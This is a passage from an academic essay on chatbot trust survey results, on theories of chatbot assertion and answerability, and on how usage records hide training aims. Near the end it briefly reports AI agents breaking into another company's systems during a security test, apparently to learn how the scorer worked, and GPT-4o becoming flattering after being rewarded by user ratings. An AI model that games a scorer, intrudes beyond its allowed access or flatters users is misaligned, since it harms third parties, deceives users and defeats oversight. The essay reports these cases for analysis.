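People who used chatbots at least weekly were more likely to trust them on every topic, with odds 3.3 to 4.5 times those of everyone else. Good experiences may have led them to trust chatbots, or people who already trusted chatbots may use them more. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and satisfied users may not have noticed the errors in what they read.

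People also use chatbots for reasons other than trust. About 31 per cent of weekly users turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which includes talking through relationship problems, the topic on which people trusted chatbots least. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. Late at night, for example, the woman with the headache can ask a chatbot more easily than a pharmacist.

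The sample matched the UK population by age, gender and region, but its members had signed up to take surveys online. Nearly 93 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Since regular users trust chatbots more, the percentages in the table are probably too high for the country as a whole.

Knowing whether people think a chatbot is telling them something or merely displaying a result would help the debate about assertion. The survey's closest question is about how human-like conversations with chatbots feel. Among weekly users, 45 per cent chose "slightly", 36 per cent "moderately", 12 per cent "not at all" and 5 per cent "completely". Someone could choose "moderately" either because they believe there is a speaker or because they are playing along with a make-believe one, as Mallory proposes.

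Trust does not show whom people hold responsible either. A passenger may trust a bus timetable and, when the bus fails to come, complain to the bus company without thinking that the timetable lied. To find out how people see chatbots, researchers would need to describe a case like the woman's and ask people whether the chatbot lied, whether it made a mistake, and whether they blame the chatbot, its maker or the woman.

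How much the replies would matter depends on the theory. If answerability is a status that people give one another, as Brandom's followers hold, then widespread willingness to hold chatbots to their word would help make chatbots answerable. Butlin and Viebahn require more than this, because on their account losing credibility must also be bad for the chatbot. They also require the audience to keep track of credibility, which Enock and Margetts did not measure. Enock and Margetts asked about chatbots in general, so their results cannot show whether people trusted Gemini less than its more reliable competitors.

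### What use leaves hidden

People can give a system a purpose by using it, but records of that use don't show what the system was trained to do. Suppose one company trains a chatbot on checked answers about medicines and another trains one on whatever answers raters liked. If people ask both chatbots the same questions, the two companies could publish identical charts of what their chatbots are for.

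The way people use a model can help shape later ones. Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages only from users who had not refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. But their charts don't show which messages the company trained on, or whether it rewarded answers for being true, for being popular or for something else.

Behaviour sometimes suggests an aim that no user had. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. But the same behaviour can have different origins. A chatbot might warn the woman about her medicines because a checking program rewarded correct warnings, because raters liked cautious answers,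 or because warnings are common on the health websites in its training text, and her conversation would read the same in each case.

The GPT-4o episode is unusually informative because OpenAI disclosed what it had changed in training. Users could see that the model had become more flattering, but they could not have learned from its compliments that their own thumbs-up ratings had been among the rewards.
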